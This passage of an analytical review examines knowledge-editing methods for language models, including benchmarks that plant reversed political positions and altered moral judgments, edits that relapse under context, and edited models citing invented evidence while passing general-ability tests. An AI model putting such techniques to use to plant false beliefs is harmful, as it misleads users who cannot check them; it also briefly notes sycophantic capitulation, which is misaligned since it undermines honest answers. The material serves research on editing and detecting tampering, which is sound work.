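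|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | MEMIT | 18.8 | 25.6 | 0 | 13.1 | 22.0 |
| Park and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 21.0 | 48.2 | 0 | 100 | 59.7 |
| Park and colleagues | SUIT | 25.7 | 49.7 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Cao, Wang and Schütze | ROME | – | 20 | 4 | 73 | 53 |
| Cao, Wang and Schütze | MEMIT | – | 18 | 3 | 79 | 41 |
| Cao, Wang and Schütze | In-context (IKE) | – | 6 | 0 | 5 | 86 |

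Scores on Compositionality II are almost all near zero. These questions never name the edited subject, so the formula predicts the low scores for ROME and MEMIT. Mismatched keys can't be the whole explanation, since in-context editing uses no key and also scored zero. But SAKE and MEGA, which adjust the model's internal vectors while it runs, reached 24% and 25% on the same questions.

Relation specificity matters most for opinions, because it is the equivalent of asking about Harris's other positions. ROME and MEMIT score between 22% and 53% on it in the table. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 41% to 65% for edited LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 models. So a large share of the other answers about an edited subject go wrong, which agrees with the extended CounterFact results for ROME.

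SUIT shows that this problem is separate from leakage to other subjects. The method removes from the subject key what many entities share, and limits the change in the value to two directions. On CounterFact, after 1,000 edits to LLaMA3, it preserved 74.2% of the answers about neighbouring subjects, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit. On RippleEdits, however, its relation specificity was lower than AlphaEdit's, at 50.0% compared with 59.7%. The conditions differ, but the pattern makes sense, because a key more specific to Harris helps keep the edit from changing answers about Kerry but does not separate two questions about Harris.

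Small differences between these scores mean little. MEMIT scored 13.1% on subject aliasing in one test and 79% in the other, and some of that gap must come from the set-up. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* scores only the edits that succeeded, so each of its figures is based on a different subset. Preservation was 100% in every condition in that paper, so it can't be used to distinguish between methods.

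Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both wanted and unwanted ripples in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. For each edit in RippleEdits, they listed the facts that should change and the facts that should stay the same. Averaged over five methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed took the new value, and the model went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit had the second-highest rate of wanted changes (66.8%) and the highest rate of unwanted ones (71.2%).

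They also found that edits did more damage to facts that should have been preserved when the edit's key was more similar to those facts' keys, as the formula implies. Wanted changes were most frequent at moderate similarity and could become less frequent when the keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, so they don't prove that key similarity caused the damage.

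Their remedy, JNO, plans the edit together with its consequences and the facts to preserve, and rejects an edit when the plan looks unworkable. On GPT-J it reached 65.6% relation specificity, compared with 56.2% for the next best method. Every method in that comparison received the neighbouring facts and edited them along with the main one, so the scores can't be compared with those in the table. JNO also needs a list, prepared in advance, of what should follow from an edit. Logical rules supply most of that list for facts, but somebody would have to write it for Harris's views on taxes.

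### When the old answer returns

Ripple tests mostly ask questions without the context that real questions come with. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one when other text comes first. For example, they edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to say that the president of the United States was Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but completed it with "Joe Biden" when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

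Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that mentions it. After the Wikipedia summary, the old answer returned in 55% of cases for ROME, 53% for MEMIT and 73% for AlphaEdit. After the question, the rates were 38%, 37% and 35%. All three methods had scored 100% on the plain prompt. The test set included only cases that met the paper's definition of superficial editing, so the rates are presumably lower for edits in general.

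To find the cause, they copied internal vectors from a run with the opening text into a run without it. In the early layers, at the last token of the subject, the opening text weakened the new answer but did little to strengthen the old one. In later layers, certain attention heads carried the old answer to the end of the prompt. The old answer had evidently remained in parts of the network that the edit did not change.

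Ordinary questions about a politician's position can lead an edited model back to its old answer. "Isn't Harris the one who wants to tax the rich?" has the same form as the question about Biden, and an article pasted into a conversation may well contain her old position. An edit that passes every criterion in RippleEdits could fail in such a conversation. But if a user pastes in a genuine speech by Harris in favour of the tax, the prompt contains good evidence against the edit, and returning to the old answer would be a correct reading of it. Xie and colleagues could count every return to the old answer as a failure because they chose their opening texts as attacks.

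### Why an edit does not fix its own consequences

Even for simple facts, the answer key for a ripple test depends on assumptions beyond the edit itself, though it looks objective because it comes from a database. Suppose an edit changes a woman's birthplace from Boston to Lyon. Whether her nationality should also change depends on her parents, on French and American law, and on whether she naturalised. Someone who believes her parents were American diplomats should leave her nationality unchanged, while someone who knows nothing about them should become less sure of it.

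Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that this difficulty is general. They treat editing as belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should adjust existing beliefs to new information, and point out that philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Several of the twelve problems they list apply directly to opinions.

The right conclusion to draw from an edit depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so seeing a green apple ought to support it. How much support it gives depends on how many objects one has yet to see. If the apple is the last of them, it proves the claim, but if billions are left, it gives almost no support. Two people can therefore rationally draw different conclusions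 from the same observation. To judge whether a model has responded sensibly to an edit, a tester would need to know what else the model takes to be true, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing work that had checked this.

Another problem is that a single statement can fit many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, Canadian, or some other nationality. Edits that only deny something are especially prone to this. "Harris no longer supports higher taxes on the wealthy" leaves open whether she opposes them, is undecided, or wants a smaller increase. The problem gets worse as edits become more radical. Hase and colleagues ask what would follow if the moon were made of cheese, and whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and called it rock. An edit that had Bernie Sanders opposing any tax on billionaires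 would raise similar questions about several decades of American politics.

The editor also supplies only a prompt and an answer, with no source, date or reason. An edit to a recorded position can therefore be read in at least three ways. If Harris changed her mind last week, her old speeches and votes are still part of her record, and the model should keep citing them as history. If the record was wrong all along, the model should stop citing them. If the edit is a lie, nothing true follows from it. The triple (Harris, taxes on the wealthy, opposes) is the same in each case, so anyone who writes a test with one correct answer to "What has Harris said about this?" has already chosen a reading.

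Human judges would not fully solve this. If biologists classify a new species as a vertebrate, that changes the chance that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much, and experts might reasonably disagree. Averaging their estimates would hide a split between two camps. Many claims are also vaguely worded. Hase and colleagues found "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" labelled as true in a dataset used for editing, although people disagree about what it means. "Higher taxes on the wealthy" is similarly vague because it doesn't specify which tax or who counts as wealthy.

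### A test against an ideal reasoner

To avoid the problem of labels, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which the right consequences of an edit can be calculated. They took people and other entities from Wikidata and generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about them. Some properties depend on others: place of education affects occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. They then trained a transformer with 83 million weights from scratch on the corpus until it had memorised over 90% of the 100,000 underlying facts.

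Alongside the transformer they fitted a Bayesian model, which plays the part of an ideally rational reader of the same corpus. For a person $s$, it computes the probability of an occupation $o_d$ from the places $o_u$ where $s$ may have studied:

$$
p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)
$$

Here $r_u$ stands for "educated at" and $r_d$ for "occupation". The first factor is the share of people educated at $o_u$ who have the occupation. The second is the probability that $s$ studied at $o_u$, which the model gets by counting sentences about this person's education. The model treats an edit as extra sentences supporting the new fact, either 1,000 or just enough to make it 95% probable. Suppose 60% of people from a certain university are politicians, compared with 10% of people from elsewhere. If an edit makes it 95% probable that someone studied there,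 the probability that this person is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

The transformer did not do this. Hase and colleagues edited it by fine-tuning with rank-one LoRA, and looked at the cases in which the ideal reader changes its answer about the dependent property. The edits always succeeded, and answers about other people barely changed. But on the dependent property, agreement with the ideal reader fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education to a university in San Salvador. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer did not. The model also failed to accept the statement that the edited sentence "is true".

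Hase and colleagues suggest one reason to expect such failures. Training on a fixed body of text never requires a model to take in a new fact and revise its other answers, so a few more steps of the same training are unlikely to produce that skill. The experiment used one small model and one editing method, and the model had not learned to handle words like "not" and "or" even before the edits. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may do better.

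The ideal reader's formula estimates a person's occupation from the people who studied at the same place, with no separate term for what the corpus says directly about that person's occupation. This is legitimate in the artificial world, because the corpus generator drew the occupation sentences based on place of education. The missing term matters for opinions, because a real politician has a record of her own. If a model has learned how Harris voted on abortion, the voting habits of other people who oppose the tax should hardly change its answer about her.

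### Logic, evidence and correlation

An edited opinion can be connected to other answers in at least three ways. The first is logical: some answers follow from the meaning of the edited sentence. If Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy, she doesn't support them, and she disagrees with a senator who does. If she opposes all tax increases, she opposes an increase in the inheritance tax. If the edited model's answers deny any of this, they contradict the edited opinion, regardless of its other answers.

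Evidential consequences are claims that an edit makes more or less probable because of how the world works. A politician who opposes a tax has probably voted against bills that contain it and accepted endorsements from groups that oppose it. How probable this is depends on background beliefs, such as beliefs about how often she votes with her party.

Correlational consequences arise because people who hold one view tend to hold another. In the United States, politicians who oppose higher taxes on the wealthy are also more likely to oppose abortion rights, although tax rates have no bearing on abortion.

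Views on welfare show how these connections mix. Opposing the tax does not logically commit anyone to smaller welfare payments, since a government can borrow or tax something else. It is still some evidence of support for smaller payments, because a politician who turns down one source of revenue has less to spend. The two views are also correlated, since both are common among people who distrust government. If an edited model becomes less favourable to welfare, an observer can't tell which connection produced the change.

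Few people would object to counting an edit's logical consequences as propagation. Evidential consequences count too, at least when the editor wants a coherent model and not just a changed sentence, though the right change may be to a probability rather than to the answer. People disagree about correlational consequences.

One argument for counting them as propagation is that forecasters use whatever evidence improves their predictions. A sensible forecaster guessing a little-known state legislator's view on gun control will consider the legislator's views on taxes. Hase and colleagues' ideal reader similarly infers a person's occupation from other people with the same education, and a model that ignores this correlation is scored lower.

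A second argument starts from some researchers' view that a language model simulates the many people whose writing it learned from and has no single set of beliefs of its own. On this view, which Hase and colleagues discuss without settling, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. If an edit makes the model sound like an opponent of taxing the rich, the most faithful continuation is what such a person would typically write about other topics, so the model's answers about abortion would change too.

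This argument is limited by a distinction that Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) draw in *Are Language Models Rational?* between beliefs, which are defective if false, and imaginings, such as picturing oneself as a head chef, which are not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text serve to match that text, so they may not be beliefs even if they represent the world, and norms of coherence may not apply to them. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states truth as a goal, and then the norms may apply. A purely predictive model is right to follow the correlations in its training text, because its goal is to match that text. Coherence requires a chatbot trained for truthfulness not to contradict itself, but someone can oppose a tax and support abortion rights without contradiction, so coherence gives no reason to change the second view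 because of the first.

The case for calling the change leakage is even stronger when the person's view is on record. Harris's position on abortion is documented and the edit did not concern it, so a model that revises it to fit the typical opponent of the tax replaces evidence about her with a stereotype. Correlations between opinions also vary by place and period, because they reflect which groups happen to be in coalition. Hase and colleagues raise another possibility, that a model resembles a database more than a person. In that case, the editor is responsible for keeping its contents consistent, and any change the editor did not ask for is an error.

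I would not expect one rule to cover all of these, because the right answer depends on the question put to the model.

When a politician's position is documented, a shift in the model's answer that rests only on correlation is leakage. When the position is undocumented, the model can reasonably assign it a somewhat higher probability, but it should not state flatly that the politician holds the view. For a chatbot's own opinions, the fact that people who hold one view tend to hold another is no reason to adopt the second, so the change is leakage unless the editor wanted a whole persona.

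These distinctions are hard to build into an edit. ROME optimizes its value vector for one answer, while the best reply about an undocumented position might be "probably opposed, but there is no record". Hase and colleagues note that a model can express such uncertainty in its wording or in the probabilities it assigns to words, and that an edit may change only one of them.

A tester can check an edit's logical consequences against fixed answers, as RippleEdits does, and check that the subject's documented positions on other issues have not changed. Questions that depend on evidence or correlation are harder to test, because the tester must first state how to interpret the edit and what range of probabilities is acceptable. Otherwise, the same change in an answer about welfare could count as a success in one benchmark and a failure in another.

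## Editing the recorded positions of public figures

Cao and colleagues presented FOE (Factual Opinion Editing with Evidence), their benchmark for edits to recorded positions, at the ACL conference in July 2026. They found that after a ROME edit to one of a politician's positions, the model's answers about that politician's other positions were almost never correct.

### How FOE records and reverses a position

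FOE takes its positions from VoteMatch, a feature of the OnTheIssues website that covers twenty issues, according to Ballotpedia's *On The Issues Vote Match*. OnTheIssues' *About our methodology* describes the procedure for a related quiz. Most politicians don't answer the questions themselves, so the staff collect citations, match each one to a possible answer, and record the answer with the most citations. For example, "green jobs" counts as wanting strong investment in renewable energy, and an "All of the Above" energy policy counts as preferring more drilling.

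If VoteMatch works the same way, a recorded position is a summary, and a politician with a mixed record can get the same label as a consistent one. FOE drops the neutral entries and keeps only those marked as support or opposition. Cao and colleagues also dropped positions that their two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, did not already know. They asked the models to label each position as support, oppose, neutral or unsure, and removed the records that the answers contradicted. This left 2,178 positions held by 261 figures, with 2 to 15 per figure, in 19 categories of international, domestic, economic and social issues.

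Every edit reverses the recorded position. The target is a full sentence, such as "Donald Trump supports 'Higher taxes on the wealthy'", and the edited question asks for his opinion on that issue. For most of the test questions, GPT-4.1 then gives the model's free-text answer a consistency score:

- 0 if the answer does not clearly state the position being tested;
- 1 if it states the position but gives no evidence, or gives evidence that lacks a source or contradicts the position;
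- 2 if it states the position and supports it with consistent, sourced evidence.

Questions about the edit test for the new, false position, while locality questions test for the original one. Cao and colleagues instruct GPT-4.1 to ignore whether the evidence is true, so an invented speech earns as many points as a real one. To check GPT-4.1's grading, team members graded Llama's answers to the edited question for a sample of 200 edits, and they agreed with GPT-4.1 on every answer after ROME and FT-M edits. Cao and colleagues report no such check for the locality questions.

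### The same figure and the same issue

FOE has two locality tests. Same-figure locality measures whether the edited politician's position on another issue stays the same, such as Harris's position on LGBTQ+ rights after an edit to her position on a tax. Same-issue locality measures whether another politician's position on the edited issue stays the same, such as John Kerry's position on that tax. The table gives both scores for all eight methods, and also efficacy, the score on the edited question.

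| Method | Llama: efficacy | Llama: same figure | Llama: same issue | Mistral: efficacy | Mistral: same figure | Mistral: same issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 | 1.73 | 1.74 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 1.46 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 1.14 |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| AdaLoRA | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
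| DPO | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| ActAdd | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| CAA | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| BiPO | 0.54 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.09 | 1.43 | 1.37 |

ROME eliminates nearly all of the original answers about the same figure but keeps many of those about other figures. FT-M, LoRA and AdaLoRA (a variant of LoRA that gives more capacity to the matrices that matter most) eliminate nearly all of both. DPO, which trains the model to prefer the new statement over the old one, preserves more of the original answers but also changes the targeted answer less often.

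ActAdd, CAA and BiPO compute a "steering vector" from the contrast between the old and new positions and add it to the model's internal activations while it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. They have some of the best locality scores, but mostly because their edits failed. BiPO barely changed any of Mistral's answers, including the edited one. ActAdd did worse on Llama, where it damaged both kinds of neighbouring answer without reliably producing the new position.

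The leakage formula predicts ROME's pattern if the edited subject was the politician's name. Cao and colleagues' appendix says that they edited the fifth layer, but not which words they used as the subject. They probably used the name, because their triple of figure, issue and opinion puts the figure where a factual triple has its subject. Their question template also puts the name before the issue, so the questions about Harris's different positions share one subject key. If the subject were the issue, the edit should damage Kerry's view of the tax more than Harris's view of LGBTQ+ rights. But inferring the subject from the results and then counting the same results as support for the formula would be circular.

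Better support comes from factual edits. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model gives the right answer a higher probability than the inserted one. On GPT-J, a ROME edit cut this score from 80.4% to 6.8% for other facts about the same subject, but only from 84.3% to 79.6% for the same relation with other subjects. On GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning lowered both scores, from 85.6% to 51.3% for the same subject and from 79.6% to 40.8% for the same relation. These results suggest that ROME ties the new answer to the subject, while fine-tuning ties it to the whole prompt. Limiting how far fine-tuning could move GPT-J's weights kept both scores above 77%, but the edit then carried over to reworded prompts only 45% of the time. The poor locality of FT-M and LoRA in FOE may therefore depend on how strongly Cao and colleagues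 trained them.

The formula does not show whether later layers filter out an edit that is irrelevant to the question. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, found that later layers often amplify such an edit, because some attention heads at the end of the prompt attend too strongly to the edited subject's last token. On Llama-3-8B, ROME cut the score for other facts about the subject from 92.7% to 29.4%, while the score for neighbouring subjects fell only from 87.2% to 82.2%. Penalising the excess attention during the edit raised the score for other facts about the subject to 47.7%, so the excess attention accounts for part of the damage.

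In both factual studies, scores for answers about other subjects fell by about five points, while Llama's same-issue score in FOE fell by more than half. Politicians may have more similar keys than the subjects of random facts. But the scores also measure different things, and FOE's can fall even if the model's view of Kerry stays the same.

### What 0.08 and 0.75 can show

The consistency score combines whether the model states the position with whether it gives evidence for it. If the edited model still says that Kerry supports the tax but no longer cites a vote, its score falls from 2 to 1. The answer has changed, but few people would call this a change in Kerry's recorded position.

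The averages still put limits on how many answers kept the original position. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of answers that score 1 and 2. The average score is $s = p_1 + 2p_2$, and the share that clearly states the original position is $p_1 + p_2$. This share must lie in the range

$$
\frac{s}{2} \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 \;\le\; \min(s, 1)
$$

The lower limit applies if every answer that states the position also has good evidence, and the upper limit if as few as possible do. The next table applies this to the published averages.

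| Test | Original position stated, before the edit | After a ROME edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same figure | 87–100% | 4–8% |
| Llama, same issue | 87–100% | 38–75% |
| Mistral, same figure | 71–100% | 4–7% |
| Mistral, same issue | 73–100% | 57–100% |

An answer that states the original position without any support scores 1, so Llama's score of 0.08 on the same figure means that at least 92% of its answers failed to state the position. Its score of 0.75 on other politicians is consistent with anywhere from 12% to 62% of answers losing the original position. Mistral's fall from 1.46 to 1.14 could be due entirely to answers losing their supporting evidence without losing the position.

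To help separate the two, Cao and colleagues also kept the ROME edit unchanged and put a request for evidence before the question. The same-issue score rose from 0.75 to 0.98 on Llama and from 1.14 to 1.59 on Mistral, above the unedited Mistral's score without the request. The same-figure scores hardly changed, reaching 0.18 and 0.13. Lost evidence probably accounts for much of the same-issue decline, at least on Mistral, but little of the same-figure decline.

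GPT-4.1 gives a score of 0 to answers that reverse the person's position, but also to answers that attribute no opinion to the person and to nonsense. The very low same-figure scores still give a clue about what leaked. If the tax edit had simply spread the word "opposes" to every question about Harris, the model would still have been right about the things she does oppose, such as an absolute right to gun ownership, and a fair number of answers would have scored at least 1. At most 8% did on Llama, so the edit must have had a cruder effect than that, unless nearly all the test questions concerned positions opposite to the edited one.

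The edited model may be repeating the target sentence, so that when asked about LGBTQ+ rights, it would answer that Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy. This would fit how ROME works, since it optimises the value vector for a sentence that names both the issue and the stance. Cao and colleagues don't print the model's answers to the locality questions, so I can't confirm it. But if this is what happened, the model did not infer Harris's social views from her edited economic ones, and the low score is not evidence about whether language models treat political opinions as linked.

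### A new position with the old evidence

ROME's average efficacy of about 1 on Llama means that a typical edited answer gives the new position without good evidence for it. The average on Mistral is 1.30, which implies that at least 30% of its answers included consistent evidence. In the examples that Cao and colleagues print, the two models fail in different ways. After an edit that has Harris supporting an absolute right to gun ownership, Llama's answer is a single sentence stating that position. Mistral's answer also states it, but adds that "this is a bit misleading" and describes a bill she backed to ban assault weapons.

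The choice of layer does not seem to be the reason. In a test with 100 edits on Llama, efficacy stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 for every layer tested from the third to the thirteenth, and fell to 0.86 at the fifteenth.

Such contradictions can occur even without damage to the weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, studied the same problem with facts, as when a model's reply places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then corrects this to Paris. Depending on the editing method, an edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed its new answer in 4.1% to 29.3% of replies to direct questions, and more often when the question mentioned both answers and asked for details about the subject. When they forced an unedited Qwen-2.5-7B to begin its reply with the false answer, it went on to contradict that answer 95.6% of the time. The rate fell to 6.6% when they supplied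 a story that explained the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the tower.

Editing a politician's position creates much the same problem. The edit inserts a conclusion, but the speeches and votes the model learned in training still support the opposite one. A story like the one about the tower could be that Harris changed her mind after some event. The edits in FOE contain no such story, so the model has no way to reconcile the new position with the record.

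The next table shows how well ROME's edits carry over to other forms of the question. The last two columns are for edits whose target sentence came with supporting evidence.

| Question | ROME, Llama | ROME, Mistral | With evidence, Llama | With evidence, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question (0–2) | 0.99 | 1.30 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| Paraphrase (0–2) | 1.04 | 1.29 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| "Does she oppose it?" (0–2) | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.57 | 1.77 |
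| "Does she support it?" (0–2) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| User challenges the answer (0–2) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Multiple choice | 94.5% | 86.0% | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| Multiple choice after weighing evidence | 33.0% | 46.4% | 73.1% | 74.9% |

Some of these are failures of logic. At least 21% of the edited Llama's answers to "Does Harris support it?" failed to state the new position clearly, although nearly all its answers to the direct question may have stated it.

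Multiple-choice accuracy fell sharply when the edited Llama had to analyse the evidence before answering. After the ROME edit, the model chose the new position 94.5% of the time when it could reply only with a letter, but 33.0% of its answers were correct when it had to give an analysis first. For LoRA, accuracy fell from 60.6% to 1.0%, and for FT-M from 81.7% to 9.1%. The second test is stricter, because the model must choose the right letter and give a sourced analysis that agrees with it. Some of the 67% of ROME answers that failed may therefore have had the new position with the wrong reasons. Even so, the letter-only score alone would have made the ROME edit look almost completely successful.

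### When the user objects

In FOE's persistence question, a user objects that the new position is wrong. In the Harris example, the user says her support for the tax is well documented and asks why the model suggests otherwise. ROME scored 0.91 on Llama and 0.98 on Mistral, while FT-M scored 0.48 and 0.66. Llama gave up the new position in at least 9% of answers after ROME edits and at least 52% after FT-M edits.

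The relapse was worse in longer conversations. Cao and colleagues ran 200 examples in which the user asks the edited question and then objects to the answer twice, in different words. They used the edits whose targets included evidence, which had started with higher scores. On Llama, ROME's average fell from 1.71 to 0.65 after the first objection and to 0.0 after the second. On Mistral, it fell from 1.84 to 1.09 and then to 0.57. FT-M ended at 0.0 on Llama and 0.51 on Mistral.

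They suggest two causes for the relapse. They made each edit with a single question and no argument, so a hostile conversation is very different from what the model was edited on. Chatbots also tend to agree with users who insist (sycophancy). Because the user's objection is always true, the experiment cannot show whether the model relapses because it retains the old knowledge or because it tends to agree. A useful control would be to press an unedited model equally hard to accept a false position. If it gave in just as often, the relapse would show little about whether the original position survived the edit.

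The relapse is a weakness for someone spreading propaganda, because a user who doubts the false claim can get the model to drop it by objecting. It gives less protection to a user who doesn't know Harris's real position and so has no reason to object.

### Targets that include evidence

When the edit target included supporting evidence, the model gave the edited position with consistent evidence far more often, as the table shows, and the edits damaged neighbouring answers less. On Llama, ROME's same-figure score rose from 0.08 to 0.29 and its same-issue score from 0.75 to 1.46. On Mistral, these scores rose from 0.07 to 0.22 and from 1.14 to 1.41. FT-M also improved, with efficacy on Llama rising from 1.00 to 1.90, but its locality scores there reached only 0.36 and 0.27.

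Cao and colleagues interpret the better locality as a sign of less overfitting. The score rewards evidence, so teaching the model to cite sources about everybody would also raise it. The limits used above show that this cannot be the only cause of the same-figure gain. On Llama, they imply that 15% to 29% of answers now state the original position, compared with 4% to 8% before. Llama's same-issue gain is almost certainly real too, because the new range of 73% to 100% barely overlaps the old one. On Mistral, the same-issue gain could still come mostly from added evidence.

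The improvement is large in relative terms, but at least 71% of Llama's answers about the edited politician's other positions still fail. Llama's accuracy on plain multiple choice also fell, from 94.5% to 81.0%, when the edits included evidence.

False answers do more harm when they are more persuasive. To support the claim that Harris opposes the tax, the edited Llama cites statements from her "2016 presidential campaign", although she ran for the Senate that year. GPT-4.1 counts this as consistent evidence, as its instructions require. Cao and colleagues suggest that a defender could check whether the cited sources exist, or look for damage to neighbouring answers. Someone who asked the edited model a few more questions about Harris would probably notice something was wrong.

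Tests of general ability would not reveal the edit. Averaged over three edits whose targets included evidence, accuracy on school mathematics, common-sense questions and fact checking stayed within two percentage points of the original on both models. Llama solved 84.0% of the mathematics problems both before and after a ROME edit of this kind, though such edits usually leave it unable to state the same politician's other positions.

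### Edits that FOE does not cover

All of these results come from single edits. Changing a politician's overall record would require editing many positions at once, and MEMIT's trouble with several facts about one John Smith suggests that this would be harder. Cao and colleagues leave such edits for later work. Both models are also small, with seven and eight billion weights, and date from 2024. In larger models, the keys of different subjects tend to overlap less, which might help same-issue locality but would not help with two questions that share the key at "Harris".

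FOE leaves out MEMIT because MEMIT's advantages lie in making many edits at once. The factual studies suggest that it would show the same pattern as ROME. Zhang and colleagues found that MEMIT cut GPT-J's same-subject score from 80.4% to 17.7%, but its same-relation score only from 84.3% to 82.1%. Wang and colleagues made one edit at a time on Llama-3-8B and found that MEMIT did worse than ROME on other facts about the subject (17.4% compared with 29.4%).

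The most important gap in FOE is that every edit replaces a true position with its opposite. The benchmark includes no edits in which a politician comes to favour a smaller tax increase or stops taking a position, and none that correct an outdated record. Real votes and speeches would support a correction, and the model might already know some of them, so its account of the evidence could change to match the edit more easily than it does for a false edit. The leakage to the politician's other positions would probably remain, because the key at the name is the same whether the edit is true or false.

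## Editing moral judgments

The two main studies of editing moral judgments seem to disagree about locality. Ripa and Davies edited how a model judges an action and measured almost no change in its judgments of other actions. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single edit can shift a model's moral answers across scenarios not mentioned in the edit.

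### Actions, verbs and judgments

Each case in CounterMoral, a benchmark by Ripa and Davies, has an action, a verb phrase, a conventional judgment, and an unconventional judgment to replace it. For example, an edit makes a model complete "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The action takes the place of the subject in a factual edit. The benchmark has a separate set of cases for each of four ethical theories.

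| Theory | What it looks at | Action | Judgment before | Judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Whether an act follows moral rules | Cheating on an exam | Dishonesty | Creativity |
| Care ethics | Relationships and other people's needs | Creating a special date list | Thoughtfulness | Redundancy |
| Virtue ethics | The character that an act shows | Paying for an item someone left behind | Generosity | Interference |
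| Utilitarianism | Consequences for everyone's well-being | Funding wildlife conservation | Protects biodiversity | Protects tourism |

GPT-4 wrote most of this material. For each theory, it listed 30 broad actions, such as keeping promises, and then about ten specific versions of each, such as keeping a promise to a friend under difficult circumstances. This gave 300 specific actions per theory. For each action, it also wrote ten rewordings of the action, ten rewordings of the verb, and ten neighbourhood prompts about other actions that deserve the original judgment.

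Ripa and Davies use the ethical theories to sort the actions, but not to make the edits. They never prompt the model to reason from a rule or weigh consequences, and a deontologist would be unlikely to describe cheating as "creativity". They conclude that editing can "alter the moral outlook of LLMs across multiple ethical frameworks", but their edits only replace the word or phrase at the end of one sentence.

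### Rewording the verb and rewording the action

Five methods were tested on GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time. The table gives averages over the 1,200 specific actions. In the first three rows, a higher score means the model ranked the new judgment first more often. The last row measures how far the edit moved probabilities on neighbourhood prompts, so lower is better.

| Test | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | SERAC | In-context (IKE) |
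|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited sentence (reliability) | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Verb reworded | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Action reworded | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Neighbourhood change | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0 | 0.0027 |

One would expect ROME's drop from 0.79 to 0.27 because its edit is tied to a subject key, which Ripa and Davies took from the last token of the action. "Stealing from a store is considered" and "Stealing from a store is seen as" have the same key. "Pocketing merchandise from a shop" describes the same act but has a different key, and most such rewordings failed to trigger the edit.

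LoRA, SERAC and IKE serve as a rough control because they use no subject key, and none of them has a gap like ROME's. LoRA does only slightly worse on reworded actions than on reworded verbs, SERAC does about equally well on both, and IKE does better on reworded actions, though it is less clear why. MEMIT does use a subject key. When Ripa and Davies used it to make all 300 edits for a theory at once, it scored 0.80 on reworded verbs and 0.26 on reworded actions, almost the same as ROME.

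On Llama-2-7b, ROME scored 0.47 for reworded actions, compared with 0.30 on GPT-2 XL, when both were tested on only the 30 broad actions per theory. The scores for reworded verbs were nearly equal (0.81 and 0.83). The edit therefore carried over to more descriptions of the same act in the larger model, but still to fewer than half. For example, a ROME-edited model might generate "creative" for "cheating on an exam" but still generate a negative judgment of a student who copies from a neighbour.

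Rewording an action can also change the moral judgment it implies. For example, Ripa and Davies suggest rewording "cheating" as "committing academic dishonesty", although the edit is supposed to remove the judgment "dishonesty". A model that doesn't label academic dishonesty resourceful has interpreted the sentence correctly. But prompts like this can't explain most of ROME's low score, because LoRA reached 0.86 on the same set.

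Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's success may mean that models spread moral reasoning across their weights more widely than factual knowledge, but the scores don't establish this. LoRA's biggest lead over ROME is on reworded actions, which ROME's choice of key is enough to explain, and the study included no factual edits for comparison. LoRA may also have scored well because the model learned to write "creativity" after any sentence of this form. Such a model would pass both rewording tests, and in FOE, LoRA edits eliminated nearly all the original answers to neighbouring questions. Only a locality test could distinguish this from a new judgment of cheating.

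### A locality test with little room to fail

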